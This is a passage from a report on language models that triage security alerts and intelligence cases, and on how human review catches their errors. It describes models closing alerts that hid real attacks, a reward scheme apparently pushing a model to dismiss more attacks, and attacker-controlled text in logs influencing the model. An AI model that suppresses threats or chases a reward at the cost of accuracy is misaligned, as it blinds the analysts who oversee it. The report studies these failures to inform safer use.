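Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, in which the same model plays separate roles. An investigator searches the logs and writes a verdict that cites the supporting records. A challenger sees the verdict and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A judge then closes the alert, escalates it, or asks for specific further evidence, for up to three rounds. The judge may close an alert only if the evidence points to a harmless explanation or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing, or failed.

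One alert was for a successful email login by the user rebecca.blake. The investigator found seven logins in three minutes from one internal address, concluded that a script was using the account, and gave 95% confidence that this was an attack. The challenger pointed out that no login had failed, that none had come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

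On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks, or 3.1% of them, and wrongly escalated 12 harmless alerts. Analysts would have received 18.4% of all alerts, barely more than the 18.0% that were attacks. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents. At the volumes that Yang and colleagues measured in a real centre, the cost would be roughly $2,600 to $14,600 a day.

The challenger and the judge probably contribute less to this than the design suggests. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, correctly each time, but all 31 alerts were false alarms, so it caught no attacks that the investigator had missed. In a smaller trial on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, the investigator alone and the full system each missed four attacks.

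Most of the fall in misses therefore seems to come from the investigator. Its instructions state that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, that the investigator should try other searches when one finds nothing, and that in a scan the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. An agency could try similar instructions before paying for a challenger and a judge, which made the system process more than five times as much text per alert.

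### What 225 alerts can show

All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website, either for hidden pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a common program for running websites. One detection rule raised 187 of them. A model that handles one request in a scan correctly will probably handle the next hundred correctly too, so the alerts are far from 225 independent trials, and applying the 3/n rule to them would give far too much assurance.

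Of the other five alerts, three came from a scan for network services and two from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine. AIDA missed four of the five. Five alerts are too few to calculate a meaningful rate, but gaining privileges is far more serious than scanning a website, and readers cannot see this failure in the overall figure of 3.1%.

The researchers also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. They kept those alerts out of the test, but the test involved the same attack, and the instructions' advice about scans suits that attack very well. On a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. That is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to rule out a miss rate of 20%.

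Attacks are also much rarer in practice. AIDA's false positive rate was 1.2%. At the 0.01% base rate in the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, analysts would receive more than 100 harmless alerts for each real one, though that would still be much better than reading every alert.

AIDA's results depend heavily on the model. When Tsegai and colleagues ran it with five open models on the 300 alerts, Qwen3.5 9B, one of the smallest, did as well as GPT-4.1. The slightly smaller Llama 3.1 8B missed 91% of the attacks, and the largest, GPT-OSS 120B, missed 39%. Gemma 4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. The five simpler methods were tested only on GPT-4.1, and a current model may do better with them.

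Counting alerts can also make a noisy attack look more dangerous than it is. When a scan raises 94 alerts, escalating one is enough to bring it to an analyst's attention, so even Chain-of-Verification would probably have revealed that someone was scanning the website. Missing an alert matters much more with a careful intruder, who may raise only one or two.

### The model as one stage in a larger system

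Canale instead counted whole attacks in a simulated company network with 200 staff and 26 types of attack. An attack counted as erased only if an earlier stage had detected it and the model then closed every alert that would have shown it to an analyst.

The model comes last in this system. Detectors first produce weak signals, such as a login at an odd hour or an unfamiliar program. Other software combines them into a risk score for each person, device or service:

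new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight of the signal)

A first signal with a weight of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.5. A second signal of the same weight raises it to 0.75, and a third with a weight of 0.6 raises it to 0.9. The software gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often, and it halves the risk every six hours if nothing else happens. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and the evidence is strong enough.

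Canale then let two of Google's models close any alert that they judged harmless with at least 70% confidence. In one two-day simulation with 73 attacks, the results were:

| | Attacks that reached analysts | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 27 | 3.3 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed 44% and 31% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found. An agency that checked only how much the queue had shrunk would have considered the models a success.

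No answer cited an event missing from the evidence, so hallucination didn't cause the missed attacks. When Canale repeated a run, all 169 verdicts were the same. A model can therefore pass tests of faithfulness and consistency and still dismiss a third of the attacks it is given.

Canale's remedy was to apply fixed rules before the model. Under these rules, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The rest go to the model, which may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. Canale also improved the earlier stages to spread risk between linked people and devices.

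In three simulations with 209 attacks, the earlier stages detected 127, or 61%. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 left at least one alert open for each of the other 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. The limits on closing alerts were only partly responsible for this result. Without them, Gemini 4 would have closed every alert for four attacks.

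In three new simulations, the same system kept 57% of the attacks, and the model erased four. The system did worst on unfamiliar attacks. Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 attack types and wrote the other ten afterwards. In the first three simulations, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the others (17%). These misses happened before the model received any input, so a better model would not have prevented them.

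Canale also trained a small model for triage with a system of rewards, and the result shows how easily a developer can set the cost of a miss without meaning to. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and nothing for sending it to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned 0.5 for sending one to an analyst. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

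Closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns a higher reward on average whenever p is below 0.4. That threshold suits a team that considers a missed attack only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which hardly any security team would accept. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the increase but could not confirm it.

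One person did all of this work, including building the network, the attacks and most of the detection rules. The simulation makes the system's task easier because every part of the network keeps logs and the links between people and devices are recorded. It also contains far more attacks than a real company of 200 would face. Canale's detection methods found the activity of a team of authorised attackers only once in 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, when limited to ten false positives a day. The percentages are therefore much less reliable than the general finding that a model can shorten the alert queue by hiding attacks.

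Attackers can also influence some of the text a model reads, such as a file name or the reason given for a login, so tests on fixed logs may understate how often the model closes alerts about real attacks.

### Results from live operations

Evidence from working security teams is thinner and comes mostly from companies with something to sell. The most careful study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tests a Microsoft product that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. The product closes those it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest.

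Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts to work on 25 real emails each, with or without the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono altered some of its verdicts to match the 80% precision and recall that Microsoft had measured on large samples. In each set of 25, the agent flagged four malicious emails and one harmless one, and cleared 19 harmless emails and one malicious one. Its "harmless" verdicts were therefore right 95% of the time, but it missed a fifth of the malicious emails.

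With the agent closing emails on its own at this level of accuracy, analysts found about three times as many malicious emails per minute. They found 70% of the malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts without the agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts need not see the emails that the agent clears, because they tend to agree with it. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. But they caught the other 54%, which the product would have closed without an analyst seeing them.

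Elastic, a software company, reports that its own security team's agents now agree with its analysts in 92% of cases, up from 60%. The team kept the same model but gave it more information, including written guidance for each detection rule, personnel data on new and departing staff, and how analysts had closed similar cases over the previous 30 days. Agencies could copy this improvement with little effort. But the analysts see the agents' verdict before they decide and can accept it with one click, so they may sometimes agree because they are deferring to the agents. The agents also treat past closures as correct, so one wrongly closed attack could lead them to close the next. Elastic does not report what share of attacks the agents miss.

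Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, divided the sorting of alerts among several agents and tested them on records from live security centres. They report a false positive rate of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. However, they describe this rate as covering alerts that the system wrongly called non-actionable, which would normally count as misses, so it is unclear whether false alarms or misses fell. The group of agents took two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. Four of the seven authors work for a security company.

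Trained classifiers, an older kind of tool than language models, have some of the best figures from live use. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes one that cut the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a miss rate of 1.36% over millions of alerts. It learns by imitating analysts' decisions, so the miss rate may not include attacks they overlooked. Even so, an agency should test a classifier alongside any language model, since the classifier may do the job better and at lower cost.

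### Intelligence and police work

None of these error rates applies to intelligence or policing. Computer alerts have a fixed format and come from a network the defender owns and can search. An intelligence service depends on what its sources supply and cannot find out afterwards how many threats it missed.

The faults behind the error rates probably carry over, and empty searches may be even more misleading, because a service that finds nothing about a man may never have collected anything on him. In Tumbler Ridge, the police and OpenAI apparently each lacked information the other had, so a model searching only one's files would have missed what the other knew.

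AIDA's rule that closing an alert needs stronger evidence than escalating it also depends on false alarms doing little harm, which is true when an analyst only has to read some logs. A police force could use the rule to decide which cases a person reads, but it would need a much stricter rule to decide whose home to visit.

Agencies outside computer security can still test for this fault by taking past cases in which the threat was real, removing the supporting records from a copy of the files, and counting how often the model closes the case. They should do the same with harmless cases, because a model that escalates everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A good model should search elsewhere when its first search finds nothing, and report what is missing if it still can't decide.

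## Making human review catch the errors

Agencies often answer doubts about a model's accuracy by promising that a person will check its work or make the final decision. The US Army's cyber command makes this promise about its AI agents, and the CIA does so about its AI assistants. The safety that human review provides depends on the share of the model's mistakes that reviewers catch, which an agency can measure just as it measures the model's error rate.

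### What a reviewer has to achieve

When a model flags cases and a person accepts or rejects each flag, a harmless case ends up treated as a threat only if both of them get it wrong:

final false positive rate = model's false positive rate × share of wrong flags the reviewer accepts

In the earlier example of a million cases, 100 of them real threats, the model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless cases. That rate had to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be right. If the model can't improve, the reviewer has to reject 99 of every 100 wrong flags to get the same result.

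Reviewers also reject some flags that are right, which lowers recall:

final recall = model's recall × share of right flags the reviewer accepts

The table shows what three levels of review would do to the model's 99 right flags and 9,999 wrong ones.

| | Real threats passed on | False flags passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts every flag | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Reviewer accepts 90% of right flags and 10% of wrong ones | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
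| Reviewer accepts 90% of right flags and 1% of wrong ones | 89 | 100 | 47% |

An agency has to measure both the share of false alarms that reviewers reject and the share of real threats that they catch. If 99% of flags are false alarms, a reviewer who rejected every flag would be right 99% of the time and would meet any limit on false alarms, but would catch no threats. A tired reviewer may come close to doing this after a few hundred false alarms in a row.

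### Threats that never reach a reviewer

Reviewing only the cases a model flags cannot raise recall above the model's own. If the model flags 60 of 100 threats, even skilled reviewers will never see the other 40.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged cases is a poor way to find missed threats when threats are rare. In the example, the 40 missed threats would be spread among almost 990,000 cases. Reading 10,000 of those at five minutes each would take another 833 hours, with only about a one in three chance of finding any of the 40. Reviewers will usually find more by reading the unflagged cases that scored just below the model's threshold, or those that an older tool flagged and the model did not. Staff also need a way to raise a case that the model did not flag.

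Summaries have the same problem. A reviewer who checks every sentence of a summary against its source can find all the false sentences and still not notice that the summary leaves out a warning. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to read the whole source, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How many hours review takes

At five minutes each, the model's 10,098 flags would take about 840 hours to review, a full week's work for 21 people. In the security centre that Yang and colleagues measured, a 1% false positive rate would produce roughly 240 to 1,340 false flags a day, which would take 20 to 112 hours to review.

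Managers can also work backwards from the staff they have:

minutes per flag = reviewers' hours × 60 / number of flags

Five reviewers working 40 hours each have a little over a minute for each of the 10,098 flags. The agency could still report that a person had reviewed every flag. A minute may be enough for some cases, but probably not for looking up a device, its owner and its recent traffic.

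Saving staff is one of the main attractions of these systems, so there is strong pressure to use fewer people. The US military's Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other data to identify targets, let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller team also leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### How often people follow wrong advice

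*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a security setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to each identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. After they answered, most received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

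People changed their answers 23% of the time, which includes changes that corrected a mistake. Among people advised by the AI, those who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people more willing to follow it, though the differences are modest. People who had identified every aircraft correctly during practice also switched less often than those who had got every one wrong.

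A later study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and did measure errors. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, and the survey group 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

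Reviewers who did as well as the cadets would accept about 830 of the 9,999 wrong flags, and reviewers who did as well as the public would accept about 1,820. Both numbers are far above the 100 or so that the agency can allow if it wants half of its flags to be right. The cadets' rate would be barely good enough for a use in which a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, where the limit was 891.

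Even these figures are probably too optimistic, because they count only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and leave out those who had already made the same mistake. In practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. If the cadets' first answers were right equally often in the real test, then about 31% of their final answers after wrong advice would have been wrong, adding the 23% who started with the wrong answer to the 8.3% who switched to it. An agency therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are without AI before it tests how well they resist wrong advice from it.

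The study can't establish why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped, but people's scores for AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials with AI advice, but this count seems to include people whose first answer was already correct.

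The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had "undergone extensive testing and training". They had good reason to give this weight, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Telling reviewers that a model has passed rigorous tests may therefore make them more likely to accept its remaining mistakes.

Identifying an aircraft in a few seconds is much simpler than checking an intelligence report. A reviewer might catch more errors with half an hour and access to the sources, or fewer when reading a fluent argument for the wrong conclusion. In Bono's email trial, which is closer to real security work, a wrong "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of malicious emails that professional analysts missed.

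*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, and concludes that over-reliance on automation can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. In 2003, for example, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automated settings.

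People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues' study of the cadets, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A rule giving a person the final word would not have saved the passengers.

A better model may also lead reviewers to catch a smaller share of its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier experiments, in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that an upgrade cuts a model's false positive rate from 1% to 0.5%, but reviewers come to trust it more and accept 12% of its wrong flags instead of 5%. The false positive rate after review then rises from 0.05% to 0.06%. Testers should therefore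 measure the reviewers again after an upgrade, since a test of the model alone would show only an improvement.

### Confident wording

A language model's choice of words can also influence a reviewer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and tested them in that language and in English. Each participant saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

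The researchers separately measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident words. They multiplied that rate by how often people relied on such answers to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds sure.

| | People relied on strongly worded answers | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
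| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the middle column is out of date. The people in the first column have presumably changed much less. On average, they relied on confident wording about 65% of the time, although they couldn't see the answer and had no evidence beyond the tone.

Having the model hedge more doesn't make people equally cautious in every language. GPT-4o used cautious phrases far more often in Japanese than in English, but bilingual people were also more willing to rely on a cautiously worded answer in Japanese than in English. An agency that tests its warnings on English speakers can't assume those warnings will work for a Japanese partner.

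Zhou and colleagues found in earlier work that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "the answer is", than on emphatic ones. Most sentences in an intelligence report are plain statements. Deleting words like "definitely" from a model's draft would therefore not make readers more careful, and might make them less careful.

### Telling decision-makers that a model was used

The people who act on a report may never have seen the model's output. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines what these people need to know. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the research from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The research drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials handled an invented threat to an election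 using made-up results from an AI classifier.

The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they usually do other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would start an investigation based on its findings, but before taking high-stakes action they wanted support from sources that a person could interpret. This is reassuring, but the officials knew that researchers were watching and that the exercise was about AI. They may be less careful with an ordinary-looking report on a busy morning, particularly if it doesn't mention a model.

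The participants generally did not want every use of AI labelled. If an analyst used a model only to find an extra source for something already known, a label might distract the reader or even make the tool seem more important than it was. They thought that in most cases the final report need only say that AI was used, because the analyst who wrote it is responsible for judging the model's limits. Hughes and colleagues recommend official guidance on when a report must disclose the use of AI, with technical details in an annex for readers who want them.

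But a general statement that AI played a part isn't very useful. A reader of the false report on the Chinese ship would have needed to know that the chatbot had identified the cargo, rather than just corrected the spelling. If a conclusion depends on the model being right, the report should say which claim came from the model and what the analyst checked it against. This takes a sentence or two, and an analyst who can't say what the claim was checked against will notice that a check is missing.

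Hughes and colleagues also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical results to one "statistical confidence" rating, which would feed into the report's usual terms for likelihood and confidence. Busy readers would prefer a single rating, but it wouldn't show whether the model tends to miss threats or raise false alarms, and how much each error matters depends on the decision.

Disclosure also helps only if the reader can use it. One official in the exercise admitted to knowing "so little about AI" that deciding felt impossible, and people with technical knowledge dominated the discussion. The researchers recommend short expert briefings before major decisions, though the briefings may become unnecessary as officials grow more comfortable with AI. It would be safer to stop them only when a model has a good record, because people can become comfortable with an unreliable tool.

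### Showing analysts the model's doubt

Analysts who work with the model directly could see more detail, such as a probability, a coloured bar or a note on what evidence is missing. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, has planned a study of which formats help. Researchers would interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them model outputs that express uncertainty in different ways. The proposal, *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), was written before any interviews took place, so it has no results.

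It does review earlier research, some of which is discouraging. Dhami and colleagues found that intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences in probability when they read words than when they saw a visual display, but interpreted both inconsistently. In an experiment by Reyes and colleagues, a visual display of uncertainty increased trust among 58% of the people who began with a negative view of AI, which is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust.

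Other results are more encouraging. Novices said they slowed down and thought more carefully when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. In a medical experiment, an assistant pointed out cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each side, which led experts to review more of those cases. Users also seem to benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is.

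An analyst can learn what to look up from "The file does not show who owns the company" but not from "70% confident." All of these displays depend on the model's doubt being accurate, though, and a model's stated confidence is often far too high. An agency should compare formats by how many wrong answers its analysts accept and how many right ones they reject. Asking analysts which format they prefer would be easier but wouldn't show which one helps them judge answers correctly.

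### Five ways to arrange the review

An agency can change the order in which reviewers see information, who sees it, and what they must do before they approve a case. The table shows the estimated extra work for the million-case example. The estimate optimistically assumes that the first reviewers accept 8.3% of wrong flags, as the cadets did, and 90% of right ones, so they forward 919 flags. The times per case are invented, and an agency should replace them with its own.

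| Design | Extra work | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the model's verdict | 1 minute on each of 10,098 flags | 168 |
| Open the original source | 3 minutes on each of 919 accepted flags | 46 |
| Use a second reader who hasn't seen the model's answer | 5 minutes on each of 919 accepted flags | 77 |
| Plant test errors | 5 minutes on each of 300 planted cases | 25 |
| Require extra proof before irreversible action | 1 hour on each of the 149 flags that both readers accept | 149 |

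Reviewers can record their own decision before the software shows them the model's verdict. This gives them a position to defend, and it leaves a record of how often seeing the verdict changed a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. Bono's results suggest that judging first could help, since analysts who never saw the wrong verdict missed far fewer malicious emails. The aircraft experiments don't show how much it helps, because every participant judged first. Many of them still switched to the wrong answer.

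Reviewers who see only flagged cases know the model's verdict before they start. Mixing in some unflagged cases can hide it, but this adds to the hours in the table. When the model is used to spare people from reading a long document, reviewers who must judge before seeing its verdict have to read the document anyway, so this design suits short cases and the few long ones that matter most.

**Opening the source.** For each claim that the decision depends on, the reviewer opens the original document and copies out the words that support it. Ticking a box marked "source checked" is quicker, but someone can tick it without looking. Looking for the supporting words would have exposed the invented football match, which had no source. It won't catch a false statement in the source, and it is weaker against the error that Mezzi and colleagues found, where a model names a group as the attacker when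 the document only mentions it in passing. To catch that error, the reviewer has to read the surrounding paragraphs.

Neither the aircraft experiments nor Bono's trial tested this design, so the evidence for it comes from cases like these. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking a model's output by hand could use up all the time the model saved. Checking only the decisive claims takes less time. A report with five such claims needs about fifteen minutes, which is reasonable before sending out a boarding party but too long for a routine daily summary.

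**A second reader.** A second person assesses the flags that the first accepted, seeing the evidence but neither the model's answer nor the first reader's. If the two readers' mistakes are independent and each accepts 8.3% of wrong flags, the share that gets past both is:

0.083 × 0.083 ≈ 0.7%

This would bring the final false positive rate to about 0.007%, which is within the limit. Of the 149 flags left, 80 would be real threats. But between them, the two readers would have rejected 19 of the 99 threats the model found, so a third person should probably look at the cases they disagree on.

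The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each reader accepts 31% of wrong flags, about 960 of them get past both, and precision is only 8%. As with a second model, a second reader doesn't help if both make the same mistakes, as two people who trained together may well do. An agency should therefore test pairs of readers on cases with known answers before it assumes that their error rates can be multiplied. Asking the model to check its own work is no substitute, because in the alert tests it often changed right answers to wrong ones.

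**Planted errors.** Supervisors slip cases with known answers into the queue, including wrong flags and convincing but false summaries, and count how many of the errors reviewers accept. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. Of the five designs, only this one directly measures the reviewer's share in the formula. By the 3/n rule, a team would have to reject all 300 of 300 planted wrong flags to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than 1% of them. Supervisors should also plant cases of real threats, to measure how many correct flags the team rejects.

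The aircraft experiments and Bono's trial both relied on planted mistakes, so the method clearly works as a measurement. Neither tested whether reviewers are more careful when they know some cases are planted. Planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Someone must be responsible for removing every planted case before it leaves the team, because a planted report about a ship could do as much damage as a real mistake.

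Before taking an irreversible action, the agency requires evidence that did not come through the model. The 16 British officials asked for this without prompting, which suggests that decision-makers would accept the rule but doesn't show how many errors it would prevent.

Suppose that 10% of the accepted flags are real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A separate source, such as a fresh photograph or an informant, confirms 80% of real threats and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds by 80/2, or 40, which raises them to 40 to 9, a probability of about 82%. That is enough for many purposes, but an action where a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss requires 90%. A second independent confirmation would raise the probability above 99%, but only 64% of real threats would receive both.

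Waiting for proof can therefore mean failing to stop a real attack. The agency can often take a reversible step in the meantime, such as following a ship instead of boarding it, or suspending an account instead of dismissing its owner. The agency also has to trace each confirmation back to its origin. Two reports based on the same intercept count as one confirmation, and a second analyst who agrees after reading only the first analyst's report doesn't add another.

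## Approving, monitoring and withdrawing a system

An official who has the test results for a model and its reviewers still has to decide whether to approve the use and what would end the approval. Official rules assign responsibility and require testing, but none of the main American or European rules sets a maximum error rate for a language model that looks for threats. Each agency has to set its own limit and should write it down where other people can check it.

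### American rules since June 2026

The main American framework used to be NSM-25, a presidential memorandum published as the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its companion framework banned some national-security uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. Neither is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

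The new memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The definition is sensible, but somebody still has to specify the requirement and the conditions, and the memorandum contains no numbers.

The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it as a sign of more caution. The memorandum gives some support to both views, since it blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" and also orders new testing.

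Much therefore depends on the documents agencies produce under it. A policy for governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and standard test methods were due by 3 October. Neither seems to be public. The test methods go first to two senior White House officials, and parts may stay secret, so their absence doesn't prove the work is late.

ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, requires each intelligence agency to approve AI for a given use, register its models, audit them, respond to inaccurate outputs and test for unexpected changes in performance. Each agency chooses how often to retest. Staff must be able to challenge and reject a model's recommendations, and agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive, unless secrecy prevents it.

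Most of the directive, including the duty to label, does not cover free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst could therefore paste public material into one and pass on its answer without a label.

It is also unclear how much of ICD 505 still works. Its risk practices and impact assessments refer to the 2024 framework, which no longer exists, and ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* reports that ODNI was still developing its AI policy and standards in August. Some duties are more secure because they are set by statute, which a president can't rescind by memorandum. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, §3334m* requires risk-based testing standards for the intelligence agencies and rules for tracking linked systems when a model changes.

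The best-known Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs weapons that can select and engage targets, so it doesn't cover a model that flags a suspicious ship for an analyst. Trump ordered an update by early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no public version seems to have followed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive would cover some threat-detection models, and an agency would have to check whether its own model was covered.

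Under a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, language models that federal agencies buy "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there. Every model is sometimes wrong and the rule sets no permitted error rate, so it is hard to enforce. The disclosure terms may be more useful, because a reseller may have to reveal the filters and hidden instructions it has added to a model, and either could change the error rate.

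### No common standard for checking output

Intelligence experts told CNN in September that parts of the American government use different tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output, according to the Hindustan Times. The Indian Express reports that a source familiar with current policy also admitted there is little clear guidance on preventing AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or the military's own troops.

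Some variation is reasonable, since a tool that sorts network alerts needs different tests from one that translates letters. It causes problems when one agency acts on another's report. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no common label or test record to look for. A shared format for approval records would help even if every agency kept its own limits.

Two rules that took effect in September 2026 don't fill this gap. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon now treats AI-written code as "unverified input", requires a person to approve AI changes to critical functions, and makes teams record the models and versions they used. An intelligence agency could apply all three requirements to AI-written sentences in a report, but the rule covers only software.

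The Department of Homeland Security also revised its AI directive. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including the ban on prohibited uses. The directive also encourages offices to share their models. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that one office will use a model that another built and tested for a different mission. Sharing a model saves money, but the second office would need to run its own tests because its cases and base rate are different.

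### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the use, so an intelligence service's model comes under the Act if police start using it for ordinary criminal investigations.

The Act classes some police uses as high-risk, including judging how reliable evidence is, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during an investigation. A model that only prepares material, for example by translating it, may be exempt from the high-risk duties unless it profiles people. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Suppliers must state the accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Police must monitor the system and suspend it if it presents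 a serious risk. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but a police force can ask a supplier for accuracy figures now.

Britain relies more on guidance. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Police chiefs adopted a covenant on AI in 2023 that commits forces to principles such as transparency and accountability. Each force would still have to decide how many fabrications, such as invented football matches, it could tolerate in its reports, and how it would detect them.

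### Who decides that a model is reliable enough

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over who may limit how a model is used. Hegseth's January strategy called for fast, wide access and for contracts that allow any lawful use. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the company would not knowingly supply them for that purpose. Anthropic also refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and in October Anthropic was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA.

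The government's best argument is that a military can't depend on a tool that its supplier may switch off during a war. The White House's June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Elected governments and their commanders answer for the consequences of a strike, and a company doesn't know the circumstances an officer faces when making the decision.

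Anthropic's best argument is that a developer sees its model fail in far more settings than any one customer does. If the developer knows that the model is unsuitable for a job, a contract forbidding the developer to refuse would not make the model more suitable. A developer also has commercial reasons for its claims, though Anthropic's position in this case put contracts at risk.

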